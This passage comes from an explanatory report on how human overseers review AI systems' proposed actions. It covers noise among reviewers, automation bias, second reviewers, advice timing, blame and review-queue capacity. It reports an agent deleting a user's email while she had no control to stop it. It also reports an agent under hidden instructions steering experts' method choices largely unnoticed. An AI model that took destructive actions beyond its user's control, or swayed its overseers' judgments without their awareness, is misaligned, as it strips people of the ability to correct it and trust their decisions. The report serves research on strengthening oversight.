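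Professionals differ widely too. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. Without it, individual radiologists spotted between 20.0% and 92.7% of real abnormalities, although the middle half were within about 15 percentage points of each other.

### Three sources of variation

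Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgments that should be identical "noise". *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) applies their scheme to cancer doctors, and the scheme fits overseers just as well.

Level noise is a stable difference in strictness, as when one overseer rates nearly everything riskier than her colleagues do. Stable pattern noise is a lasting difference in how people read particular cases. Two overseers who are equally strict on average may still differ, with one worrying about odd pressure readings and the other about commands that close valves. Occasion noise is one person's inconsistency, which can come from tiredness or time pressure. An example from the book *Noise*, as described in The Conversation, is a fingerprint analyst who judges the same print a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another.

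Suppose the water company's overseers rate the risk of each proposal from 0 to 100. Differences in strictness have a standard deviation of 10, differences over particular cases 12, and inconsistency from one occasion to the next 8. If the three sources are independent, their squares add up:

total noise = √(10² + 12² + 8²) = √308 = 17.5

If a proposal's average rating across all overseers would be 40, about two thirds of individual ratings will fall between 22 and 58. Suppose company policy is to intervene at 50 or above. If ratings follow a bell curve, a single overseer will then stop this proposal 28% of the time, depending on who is on duty and how she is doing that day.

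Averaging the ratings of two independent overseers divides the noise by √2, to 12.4, and lowers the chance of stopping the proposal to 21%. Asking the same overseer twice lowers the noise only to 16.6, even if she has forgotten her first rating, because her strictness and her way of reading the case stay the same and only the occasion noise shrinks. If overseers agreed on what a rating of 50 means, and this completely removed the differences in strictness, the noise would fall to 14.4 without any extra reviews.

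None of this corrects a mistake that everyone makes. Mean squared error is the square of the bias (the average error) plus the square of the noise. If overseers rate risks 15 points too low on average, the typical error is 23.1 with one reviewer and 19.5 with two, and it can't drop below 15 however many reviewers the company adds.

A company can measure its own figures with a noise audit, in which several overseers judge the same cases separately. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) arranges the judgments in a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each case. The standard deviation of the row averages is the level noise. To measure occasion noise, the company has to show each overseer some cases twice, far enough apart that nobody recognises them. In the example, the differences between a person's two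 ratings would have a standard deviation of 11.3, which is √2 times the occasion noise of 8. The disagreement that remains after accounting for level and occasion noise is stable pattern noise.

Differences between the column averages don't count as noise, because some proposals are riskier than others. Kejriwal and colleagues found noise even when people judged whether short everyday statements were plausible, so a company should expect some noise in judgments about pumps.

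### Errors that overseers share

A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two people make different mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their ratings reduces the noise only from 17.5 to 15.2, and adding more reviewers with the same correlation cannot bring it below 12.4.

Reviewers can make the same errors without speaking to each other. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) points out that people's judgments become correlated when they use the same decision aids. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a single authoritative source that many people consult privately, which also makes their judgments correlated.

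Suppose the AI rates a faulty proposal 30 points too low, and each overseer moves halfway from her own rating towards the AI's. The overseers' ratings are then 15 points too low on average, but they differ from each other half as much as before.

| | Noise, one overseer | Typical error, one overseer | Typical error, average of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI rating | 17.5 | 17.5 | 12.4 |
| AI rating 30 points too low | 8.8 | 17.4 | 16.2 |

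A single overseer does about as well as before, but adding a second has lost most of its benefit. A noise audit would not detect this, because the overseers agree more than they used to. The company should have at least some cases rated by people who haven't seen the AI's view, and compare their ratings with what later proved true.

### What predicts good oversight

*Beyond AI advice* found that people who are more accurate alone tend to be more accurate with AI, across five sets of decisions that included judgments about skin cancer, faked videos and rearrests. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, found that junior clinicians using AI did worse than senior ones. Their diagnostic odds ratio, a measure of how well a reading separates broken bones from unbroken ones, was about an eleventh of the seniors'. But the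 difference was statistically significant only after the analysis adjusted for the type of scan.

Expertise is a much weaker guide to how much a person gains from the AI. In the X-ray study, radiologists estimated probabilities on a 100-point scale, and the AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. Years of experience, specialisation in chest images and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit, either separately or together. The size of the AI's errors mattered more.

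Catching the AI's mistakes is another skill, and there is little evidence on it. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, cites earlier findings that experienced recruiters trust their own decisions more, rely on the system less and show less automation bias, but its own participants were students. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers mostly measure expertise by asking people to rate themselves, and often don't examine how expertise relates to the reliance they measure.

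People are much less likely to follow advice when they are confident in their own answer. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants gave a first answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. They then adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time at the lowest confidence and 35.9% at the highest. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so the result needs to be replicated.

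Such confidence helps only if it is justified. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have taken. It also cites work by Ma and others in which people with better-calibrated confidence relied on AI more sensibly. An overseer needs to know how often she is right compared with the AI on the type of case in front of her.

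Some people also have a strong general tendency to let AI do the work. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), differences between participants accounted for 82% of the unexplained variation in whether they handed their answers over to an AI assistant. If a typical participant handed over half their answers, someone one standard deviation above would hand over 98%, and someone one standard deviation below would hand over 2%. Confident people and people who enjoy thinking handed over less, while trust in AI made no significant difference.

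*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found nearly the reverse. Enjoyment of thinking did not significantly predict whether people used AI on a task (coefficient −0.07), but optimism about AI did (0.26). Neither study measured how well people catch faulty actions, so questionnaires about attitudes are a weak basis for choosing overseers.

Working memory, the ability to hold and use several pieces of information at once, looks more promising. It had a correlation of 0.34 with scores on the test by Mizrak and colleagues, though that leaves almost nine tenths of the variation in scores unexplained. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* cites an earlier experiment in which working memory predicted how effectively people used automation in a simulated air-defence task.

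### Experts working with AI in quiz matches

Experience of the system's failures may matter more than any of these traits. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who formed nine teams and played 24 matches with AI teammates chosen from 16 agents.

In one part of each match, an AI agent could answer on its own, and a wrong answer barred its whole team from answering that question. A team could mute an agent for the rest of the match, much as an overseer might halt an AI system. In the other part, the players agreed on a first answer, saw two agents' answers and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The study covers 387 decisions about whether to let agents answer alone and 1,440 about whether to adopt their answers.

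The players' first answers were right 42.6% of the time and their final answers 81.4%. Someone who always knew which of the two agents to believe would have reached only 77.5%. The remaining mistakes came more often from too much distrust than from too much trust. Teams rejected correct advice in 3.7% of the cases where they needed it, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.5% of the cases where they had one. When one agent agreed with the players' wrong answer, teams rejected correct advice about 60% of the time.

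Being good at quizzes did not make a team good at using AI. One strong team, Team 8, rejected too much advice, while a weak one, Team 4, accepted too much. Nine teams are too few to establish a rule, but these examples do show that hiring the most knowledgeable people won't by itself prevent bad overrides.

Of the muting decisions, 73% came later than they would have with perfect foresight, so teams mostly tolerated a bad agent for too long. Some delay is unavoidable, since a team has to see some errors before it has grounds to mute. Only 18% came too early, but by an average of almost ten questions in a twenty-question match. The one team that lost points by muting was a strong team that muted too readily. Experts can therefore trust an AI too long when it acts alone and still be slightly too suspicious of its advice.

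Teams also seemed to learn from watching the agents. On the hardest questions, when the two agents disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 87.5% over the tournament. The rounds had different themes, so easier material may explain part of the rise.

The agents used models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the question writers deliberately targeted AI weaknesses. With a more accurate AI, people who were just as suspicious would probably reject it wrongly more often, while people who had learned to trust it after a long run of successes might miss its rare faults.

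### Whether pressure widens the differences

None of the experiments described so far directly tests whether load or a deadline widens the gap between good and poor overseers. Swaroop and colleagues expected people who over-rely on AI early in a session to do so later too, but such a lasting difference between people could be just as large without a deadline.

Laboratory work without AI suggests that the benefit of working memory depends on the kind of load. Yu, Chang and Yang (2014), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and workload capacity*, found that people with more working memory coped better with several signals at once when the signals came through both sight and hearing, but not when all the signals were visual. An overseer who must watch a screen and follow the radio might therefore benefit more from a good working memory than one who only watches a screen.

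Shortening a deadline could first widen the performance gap between overseers and then close it. If one overseer needs 6 seconds for a proper check and another needs 11, both can finish in a 30-second window, but only the faster one can finish in a 10-second window. In a 4-second window neither can finish, and they will perform about equally badly.

Researchers who test whether pressure makes overseers differ more have to allow for chance. If overseers were each tested on six faults and all had a true catch rate of 80%, their scores would still have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. If pressure lowered everyone's true rate to 50%, the standard deviation would rise to 20, and the overseers would seem to differ more even though their true rates were still identical.

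Such a test also needs many people. If pressure increased the standard deviation of true catch rates from 20 to 25 percentage points around an average of 50%, a study with six faults per person would need roughly 630 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With 30 faults per person, it would need about 220. The flood study had 120 people per condition, which is far too few.

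### Adding a second reviewer

In theory, a second overseer improves the catch rate greatly. If each catches 70% of faults independently and either can stop an action, together they catch 91%, and a third person raises this to 97.3%. False alarms accumulate in the same way. With the water company's earlier figures (10% of proposals faulty, a loss of 50 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm), the options compare as follows:

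| Arrangement | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 70% | 10% | 1.59 |
| Two, either can stop the action | 91% | 19% | 0.62 |
| Two, both must agree to stop it | 49% | 1% | 2.56 |
| One, using the best criterion | 97% | 52% | 0.63 |

Requiring two overseers to agree before stopping an action is worse than having one overseer. Letting either one stop it keeps losses about as low as persuading a single overseer to be far more suspicious, and it blocks far fewer sound proposals, but it takes twice the staff time.

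Two overseers who each catch 70% of faults would together catch 91% if their misses were independent. Real pairs catch less than this because some faults are hard for everyone. For example, if half the faults are obvious and half are subtle, an overseer who catches 95% of the obvious ones and 45% of the subtle ones still catches 70% overall. Two such overseers together catch only about 85%, even if their misses are independent within each half.

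People may also try less hard when they know someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two aviation studies in which pairs watching an autopilot detected no more failures than people working alone. In a simulated chemical plant, people in pairs checked the automation less than people working alone, and in one experiment the two together checked no more than a single person.

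In Cymek's own experiments, people searched images for rare targets, either alone or in pairs in which one inspector followed the other. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, neither loafed, and pairs found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms. When the second inspector could see the marks, the second searched for less time and raised fewer false alarms than the first, but these pairs still found more targets than individuals did. Each experiment had only about 20 people working alone and 20 in each position in the pairs, so it could have missed moderate loafing.

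It is therefore safest for the second reviewer to decide without seeing what the first one did. Twelve seconds is too short for them to work in turn, so they would need separate screens and a rule that either can hold the action.

Another way to save staff is to have a person and an AI judge each case separately, and have a second person decide only when they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* tests this method in a simulation that combines more than 41,000 existing human decisions from ten datasets. The method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The gain was 8 points for the least accurate third of people and 1.9 points for the most accurate third.

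That method is worse than ordinary advice at catching an AI's mistakes. It was about 10 percentage points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. People who had already given a correct answer kept it in 80% of cases when the AI wrongly disagreed, while the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47%. The method was still more accurate overall, because the AI was right 77% of the time. Ordinary advice is better if an error made when the AI is wrong does more than about three times as much harm as an error made when the AI is right. If the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody calls the second person.

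### Choosing overseers and testing them

A company that selects overseers should test them on cases like its own, including both faulty and sound actions. It should score sensitivity (how well they tell faulty actions from sound ones) separately from criterion (how much evidence of a fault they need before they intervene), because clearer instructions are more likely to correct a poor criterion than poor sensitivity.

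The test also has to include enough faults. If true catch rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, only about 53% of the variation in scores on a six-fault test reflects real differences between people. A candidate who catches five of the six (83%) therefore has an estimated true rate of about 68%. With 30 faults, real differences account for 85% of the variation, and a candidate who catches 25 (also 83%) has an estimated true rate of about 78%.

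High scorers will therefore tend to do worse next time and low scorers better, even if nobody has changed. This can distort estimates of who benefits from AI. When Yu, Moehring and colleagues used the same X-rays to measure both radiologists' unaided skill and their benefit from AI, the weaker radiologists seemed to gain clearly more. When they used separate X-rays for the two measures, the link between skill and benefit was no longer significant. A manager who gives a new tool to the lowest scorers should likewise judge it on new cases, and compare those scorers with equally low scorers who didn't get it.

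Pairing overseers takes similar care. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) calls a crowd wise if its combined judgment has a smaller expected squared error than that of a randomly chosen member. A crowd can meet this standard even though its best member might do better alone. If one overseer's ratings have a standard deviation of 8 around the truth and another's have 20, their simple average has 10.8. The company would do better to rely on the steadier overseer, or give her rating more weight, unless the other notices faults that she regularly misses.

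## How the AI's advice, the controls and responsibility affect the decision

Selecting and pairing overseers takes months, but a designer can more quickly change when the AI's advice appears, which actions the controls allow, and who is responsible for the result. Of the experiments described below, only the one with drones set a time limit of seconds. No such limit is reported for the others, so they only suggest how a hurried overseer might behave.

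### Advice at once, on request, or after a first answer

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. Participants received advice from a real face-recognition model, which was right on 92.5% of the pairs. They knew the advice could be wrong, but not how often.

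In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict beside half of the pairs. For the other half they could press a key to see it, and they did so 26.5% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. When the AI was right, people did slightly better if they always saw its verdict. When it was wrong, they did slightly better if they had to press the key, but that difference could be due to chance.

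People who asked for advice were more likely to follow it than people who saw it automatically. They probably asked about the pairs that puzzled them most, where they had no firm view of their own, so the difference doesn't show that asking makes people gullible. Overseers who can request advice will likewise tend to request it when they are least able to judge it.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could also ask for a score for how similar the two faces were. People who asked for the score then agreed with the AI less often, even when it was right. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people ask for a verdict when they are undecided and for a score when they already doubt the verdict. Participants asked for the score on 19.9% of pairs where the AI was wrong and 12.0% where it was right, so their doubts had some basis, but the score didn't make them more accurate.

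The third experiment had 86 participants. In one condition, they answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted their answer, which they could then change. The rates below are calculated from the shares of decisions that the paper reports.

| | Verdict shown at once | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Correct AI verdicts rejected (false alarms) | 6.0% | 4.3% |
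| Wrong AI verdicts rejected (catches) | 72% | 62% |

Asking people for a first answer didn't significantly change overall accuracy, but it led them to catch significantly fewer of the AI's errors. In 26% of the cases where the AI was wrong, people made the same mistake in their first answer, so nothing prompted them to look again. In the remaining cases they were right at first, but switched to the AI's wrong answer 16% of the time. Counting only the disagreements would have made the method seem to catch 84% of errors.

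Which method is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Showing the verdict only after a disagreement prevents about 1.6 false alarms per 100 decisions but adds 0.7 misses. It is therefore the worse method whenever a miss is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm, and in the water company's example a miss is 50 times as bad. These figures come from 258 decisions per method in which the AI was wrong, all about the same nine pairs of faces, so the exact ratio won't apply to other tasks.

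The result seems to conflict with the alien-medicine puzzles, where asking people for their own answer first reduced over-reliance under a deadline, but the experiments differ in two ways. People can solve the puzzles by working through the rules, and giving a first answer makes them do some of that work, whereas recognising a stranger's face involves less reasoning. Everyone also saw the AI's advice in the puzzles, while in the face-matching experiment people who shared the AI's mistake never learned the AI's answer.

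How often people catch the AI's errors also depends on which cases it gets wrong. Kokje and colleagues used the model's own errors, and people's first answers were right on 74% of those pairs. Hua and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs for the errors in their study, and people did far worse on them. An organisation should find out whether its staff can spot the AI's typical mistakes unaided before it spends money on the timing of advice.

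If a system that proposes actions hides its proposal until the overseer has answered, it delays the whole decision. It could instead show the gauges for the first few seconds and then the proposal. With a twelve-second window, a three-second delay takes a quarter of the overseer's time, and none of these experiments shows whether that is worthwhile.

### Explanations and overrides

An explanation can help an overseer if it lets her check the AI's answer against evidence. If the AI explains that "the pressure in pipe 4 has dropped by half", she knows which gauge to look at. A similarity score gives her no separate evidence to check, because the AI derived its verdict from that score. Kokje and colleagues cite three earlier face-matching studies in which such scores did not reduce over-reliance.

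Some explanations make people intervene more without making them better at it. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* summarises an experiment by Maria De-Arteaga, Jakob Schoeffer and Niklas Kühl in which an AI read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants saw the prediction with an explanation based either on words relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", or on words such as "he" and "she", and then decided whether to override the prediction.

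People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation pointed to gender, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others. This compares two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show what people would have done without one.

The suspicion was reasonable, because a model that relies on "she" to decide whether someone is a professor probably treats women unfairly across thousands of biographies. But its answer about a particular woman may still be right, and the overseer can't tell from the highlighted word which answers are wrong. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and a gender cue makes people override an extra 4.5% of both its right and its wrong answers. Out of 100 predictions, they catch 0.9 more errors and reject 3.6 more correct answers.

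In signal detection terms, such an explanation lowers the overseer's criterion without improving her sensitivity. That could still be useful where misses do far more harm than false alarms. But to remove a bias, the organisation would do better to compare the AI's error rates for men and women and correct the model than to rely on overseers to notice a pronoun.

A short deadline would probably make a poor explanation more harmful, as happened with the written explanations in Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment.

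### When either choice is defensible

The tasks in all of these experiments had right answers. Much expert work has several reasonable options, and an AI agent may prefer one. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts then follow the agent's preference or their own. Anthropic published its account of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, on 27 October 2026.

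Fifty professional analysts who specialise in estimating cause and effect worked with Claude Code for about an hour to advise a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative wanted to know whether a support programme made its members' farms more productive, and whether to expand or end it. To reach a recommendation, the analysts had to make four choices about method. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists some of the options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and assessing the programme for the full membership or for a narrower group of farms.

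For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and another coin flip did the same for the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

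The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The baseline is 50%, because an analyst who ignores the agent will still match a coin flip half the time. If analysts followed the agent in some decisions and ignored it in the rest, they would have had to follow it in 72% of decisions to reach 86% agreement. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate for each choice, from 92% for the measure of productivity to 81% for which farms to include.

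Some analysts stated a preference before the agent argued for its own. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. The 6% is a baseline for how often people changed their minds without being contradicted, which the pathology experiment lacked.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 54% of analysts recommended expansion when the agent favoured it and 36% when it didn't. The main analysis estimates the effect at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that this p-value comes from a one-sided test and would roughly double in a two-sided test, so the direct effect could be due to chance. The agent's estimated effect on how often analysts recommended a policy that conflicted with their own figures was 23 percentage points, which is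 also too uncertain to rely on.

The cooperative's threshold may partly explain the weaker effect. The programme was worth expanding if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, so by this stage the analysts could compare a number with a rule. But the earlier choices had helped to produce that number. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who reviews only the last step would see nothing wrong, because the recommendation would follow from the figure and the threshold.

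#### What the 86% means for oversight

The trial can't show how often people catch an AI's errors, because the option they followed was defensible and there was no faulty action to catch. Its 86% therefore shouldn't be compared with the 86.4% of Anthropic's testers who approved a dangerous command. TecnoAndroid argues that someone who follows a convincing and methodologically sound argument hasn't necessarily given up their own judgment. If two methods are equally good and the agent has a reason for one of them, accepting it saves time and doesn't make that analysis worse. A persuasive human colleague might also have won over many of the analysts, and a trial comparing the two would show how much of the effect is specific to AI.

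Any harm appears when many people use the same agent. A coin flip set the preferences of each analyst's agent, but a commercial model may favour the same method for everyone. Suppose ten teams study the same question and, without an agent, each is equally likely to pick either of two methods. The chance that all ten pick the same one is about 0.2%. If they all use an agent that favours one method, and each team follows it 86% of the time, the chance rises to 22%. Readers would probably take the agreement as a sign that the method was clearly right.

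Experiments with wrong advice give better evidence about missed errors. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 participants answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know. The AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. People who saw them said "I don't know" far less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only a little. An overseer's equivalent of "I don't know" is to put the action on hold, and a confident proposal might make her less likely to do that. Because the suggestions were always wrong, these experiments show the harm bad advice can do but not the net effect of AI advice.

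#### Whether the analysts noticed

When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. This is weaker evidence of hidden influence than it may seem, because someone asked to justify a statistical method normally gives reasons for the method and doesn't say who suggested it.

Of the analysts who answered the final questionnaire, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who said it had the larger role. Asking an overseer whether she made up her own mind is therefore a poor way to find out. It would be better to have her record a preference before the agent gives its view, or to have the agent argue for both options, though the trial tested neither.

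#### Limits of the trial

UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* lists two limits that Anthropic acknowledges: the trial covered a single task, and the researchers deliberately set the agents to favour an option. In everyday work, an agent's preference may be weaker or the expert's may be stronger. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That matters little for an effect as large as 72 points, but it is another reason not to rely on the borderline results.

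Anthropic makes and sells the agent, and all three researchers work for the company or belong to its fellowship programme. The main result does little to promote the agent, but it supports the company's case for more research on oversight. A team without ties to any AI company should repeat the trial with other tasks and agents.

Mediafax reports that 11 further analysts in the trial chose to work without AI. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with the agent, and 6 of the 11 made serious errors of method, compared with 3 of the 50 with the agent. The agent may not explain these differences, because the 11 chose their own group and had less experience on average.

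Nobody in the trial had to decide within seconds. Hurried analysts might have followed the agent even more often, because they would have had less time to think of the other option, but agreement was already at 86% and couldn't have risen much.

### Leaving the overseer fewer actions

A designer can also restrict the overseer's options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this under time pressure in *Don't blame me*. Their 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In each, an alarm sounded when something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

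A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, it left participants six, four, two or one to choose from. In the first nine situations, it always left the right action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure before rating how responsible they felt.

People with a single action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they knew less about the situation and had less to do with causing the crash. The number of actions made no detectable difference as long as there were at least two. (The paper is inconsistent about whether people with one action also judged the AI's responsibility differently. Its abstract reports no change, and its results section reports a significant difference between one action and six.)

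Accuracy followed the same pattern. People with one action chose faster and more accurately, which was inevitable because the AI had left only the right answer. But people with two actions did no better than people with six. The AI always removed the least suitable actions first, so it was probably removing ones participants would have rejected anyway, leaving the difficult choice between the best two.

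Removing plainly bad options will therefore probably reduce felt responsibility only slightly, but it may also improve accuracy only slightly. Leaving one option improves accuracy only if the AI is right. If a real system disabled the correct action in 5% of emergencies, an overseer left with one option could not take the correct action in any of them. She could only reject that option, which participants with one action did in 22 of about 700 decisions. This figure doesn't show how often people would reject a single option that was visibly wrong, because rejecting it never saved the drone in this experiment.

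Faas and colleagues ask whether requiring a human in such an arrangement serves any purpose. If the AI can reliably find the one safe action, it could take that action itself seven seconds sooner. If it can't, the overseer needs the other actions. One compromise might be to grey out the actions the AI judges unsafe but let the overseer unlock them with a second key press, which would take perhaps a second and still let her disagree.

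The experiment's participants weren't drone operators, and nobody was in danger. Every group had the same seven-second limit, so the study shows the effect of restriction under time pressure, but not the effect of time pressure itself. It also doesn't show that people who feel less responsible watch less carefully.

### Harsh mistakes and lenient ones

How readily an overseer corrects a mistake can depend on who she thinks made it and on its direction. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 Greek teachers, published in June 2026. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade, either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a fellow teacher had given the grade and the other half that an AI system had.

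Teachers corrected lenient grades about equally often whether or not they believed an AI had given them, but they corrected harsh grades less often when they believed an AI had. The AI label widened what the researchers call the grading fairness gap by 22%. Monash Business School doesn't give the underlying correction rates, so the practical importance of the effect is unclear. The gap could have grown from 10 percentage points to about 12, or from 40 to about 49.

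Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, thinks people take an AI's strictness as a sign of competence. Teachers might also assume that software applies a marking scheme exactly, and that a low grade must reflect a rule they overlooked. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade, which is another reason not to choose overseers for their enthusiasm about AI.

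A lopsided tendency like this can do harm even if the AI isn't biased. Suppose an AI gives 100 grades that are too harsh and 100 that are too lenient by the same amount. If teachers correct 60% of the lenient ones and 50% of the harsh ones, 40 lenient and 50 harsh grades remain. The errors cancelled out on average before the review, but the remaining ones pull the average grade down.

The same might happen wherever one kind of mistake looks stricter or more careful than the other. Needlessly shutting down a pumping station, blocking a payment or rejecting an application can look prudent, while failing to act looks like an oversight. Nobody has tested whether the teachers' pattern extends to such decisions or to decisions made in seconds. An organisation that uses seeded errors can check by planting both kinds of mistake and comparing the catch rates.

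### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish's examples are case histories, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, so they show how such blame arises but not how common it is.

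According to Faas and colleagues, philosophers usually hold someone morally responsible for a bad outcome only if her actions contributed to it and she understood the situation well enough to know what she was doing. Summer Yue understood that her agent was deleting her email, but for a while she had no control that could stop it. The water company's overseer could cancel the fourth proposal in her queue, but she has no time to find out whether she should. Blaming her for accepting it would put her in the crumple zone, since the company decided how many proposals she would get and how fast.

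Blame also affects decisions before anything goes wrong. An overseer who cares about her job will weigh what each mistake would do to her as well as to the pipes. If she accepts a faulty proposal, she can say she followed the system, and perhaps nobody will trace the damage to her. If she overrides a sound proposal and the pressure drops, the log contains her name and the AI's better suggestion.

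The formula for the best criterion shows how much this could matter. The unhurried overseer from the earlier examples has a d′ of 1.81, and 10% of the proposals she reviews are faulty. Suppose she chooses the criterion that minimises her own expected blame, while the company still loses 50 for each miss and 1 for each false alarm.

| How she is blamed | Suspicion she needs before intervening | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Company's loss per case |
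|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five times as much for a false alarm as for a miss | 83% | 12% | 0.1% | 4.42 |
| Equally for both | 50% | 38% | 2% | 3.12 |
| Fifty times as much for a miss as for a false alarm | 2% | 97% | 52% | 0.63 |

She is equally skilled in all three rows. In the first, she does little better than accepting everything, a policy that would lose the company 5 per case. Even treating both mistakes alike makes her far too lenient, because one harms the company more than the other. Training her to recognise faults would achieve little until the company changed what it punished.

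Blame can also encourage halting. If managers investigate every miss but never ask about a needless halt, the safest course for the overseer is to halt whenever she has the slightest doubt. Whether blame encourages or discourages halting depends on the organisation. These figures describe an overseer who thinks only about blame, while real people also care about the town's water.

Researchers could measure the effect of blame in the flood study by requiring one group to justify every override to a supervisor afterwards, a second to justify every acceptance that turned out badly, and a third to justify both. If blame matters as the table suggests, the first group should have a higher criterion than the second but about the same sensitivity. Running the study with windows of 10 and 30 seconds would show whether people protect themselves more when hurried. This is plausible because working out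 what they will be blamed for may take less time than diagnosing a fault.

Paperwork can have the same effect as blame. If accepting takes one click and overriding requires a written reason, an overseer with twelve seconds has a strong incentive to accept. The system should carry out the override immediately and collect the reason later. A fair review would cover the same things after a needless halt as after a miss: what information was on the overseer's screen, how long she had and which controls worked.

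## Sharing out limited review time

An overseer who has time to check three proposals can't check four, however fairly the company assigns blame. The company therefore has to decide beforehand which cases a person will review and what happens to the rest. It has to estimate how much review work will arrive, sort requests by their stakes and by how hard each action is to undo, limit each reviewer's workload, choose what happens when nobody answers, and test the arrangement by deliberately planting errors.

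Suppose the water company also uses AI agents for slower work, such as ordering parts, rescheduling maintenance and changing settings in its control software. The agents send 100 approval requests an hour, and a proper review takes 1.5 minutes on average. That makes 150 minutes of reviewing an hour. Three reviewers have 180 minutes between them, so three seem to be enough.

### Estimating the work

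The number of requests depends on how much work the agents do. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of teams made up of people and AI agents, calculates the number of new requests by multiplying the work agents complete by the average number of requests per piece of work, then adding random variation. Unanswered requests carry over to the next period. If the water company's agents finish 500 tasks an hour and ask about one in five, they send 100 requests an hour. Twice as many agents would send 200, which would take 300 minutes to review, and three reviewers would fall further behind all day.

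Estimates of review time should include the work that mistakes cause later. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workflows that combine people and AI, shows that a queue stays stable only if the human time each task takes, including rework after missed errors, stays below capacity on average. Suppose 2% of the water company's requests lead to a repair that takes one of the three reviewers 30 minutes. This adds an average of 0.6 minutes per request and raises the total to 210 minutes an hour. If the company timed only the reviews, it would think it had 30 minutes an hour to spare. It should also time reviewers when the queue is short, since people with a long queue may already be reviewing less carefully to save time.

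### How long requests wait

Three reviewers can keep up with 150 minutes of work an hour, but requests arrive at random, so several may come at once. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a framework for building rules and human oversight into the software that runs AI agents, estimates the wait with a standard queueing formula called Erlang C. If λ is the number of requests per minute, μ the number one reviewer can finish per minute, c the number of reviewers and a = λ/μ, then:

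B = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a)

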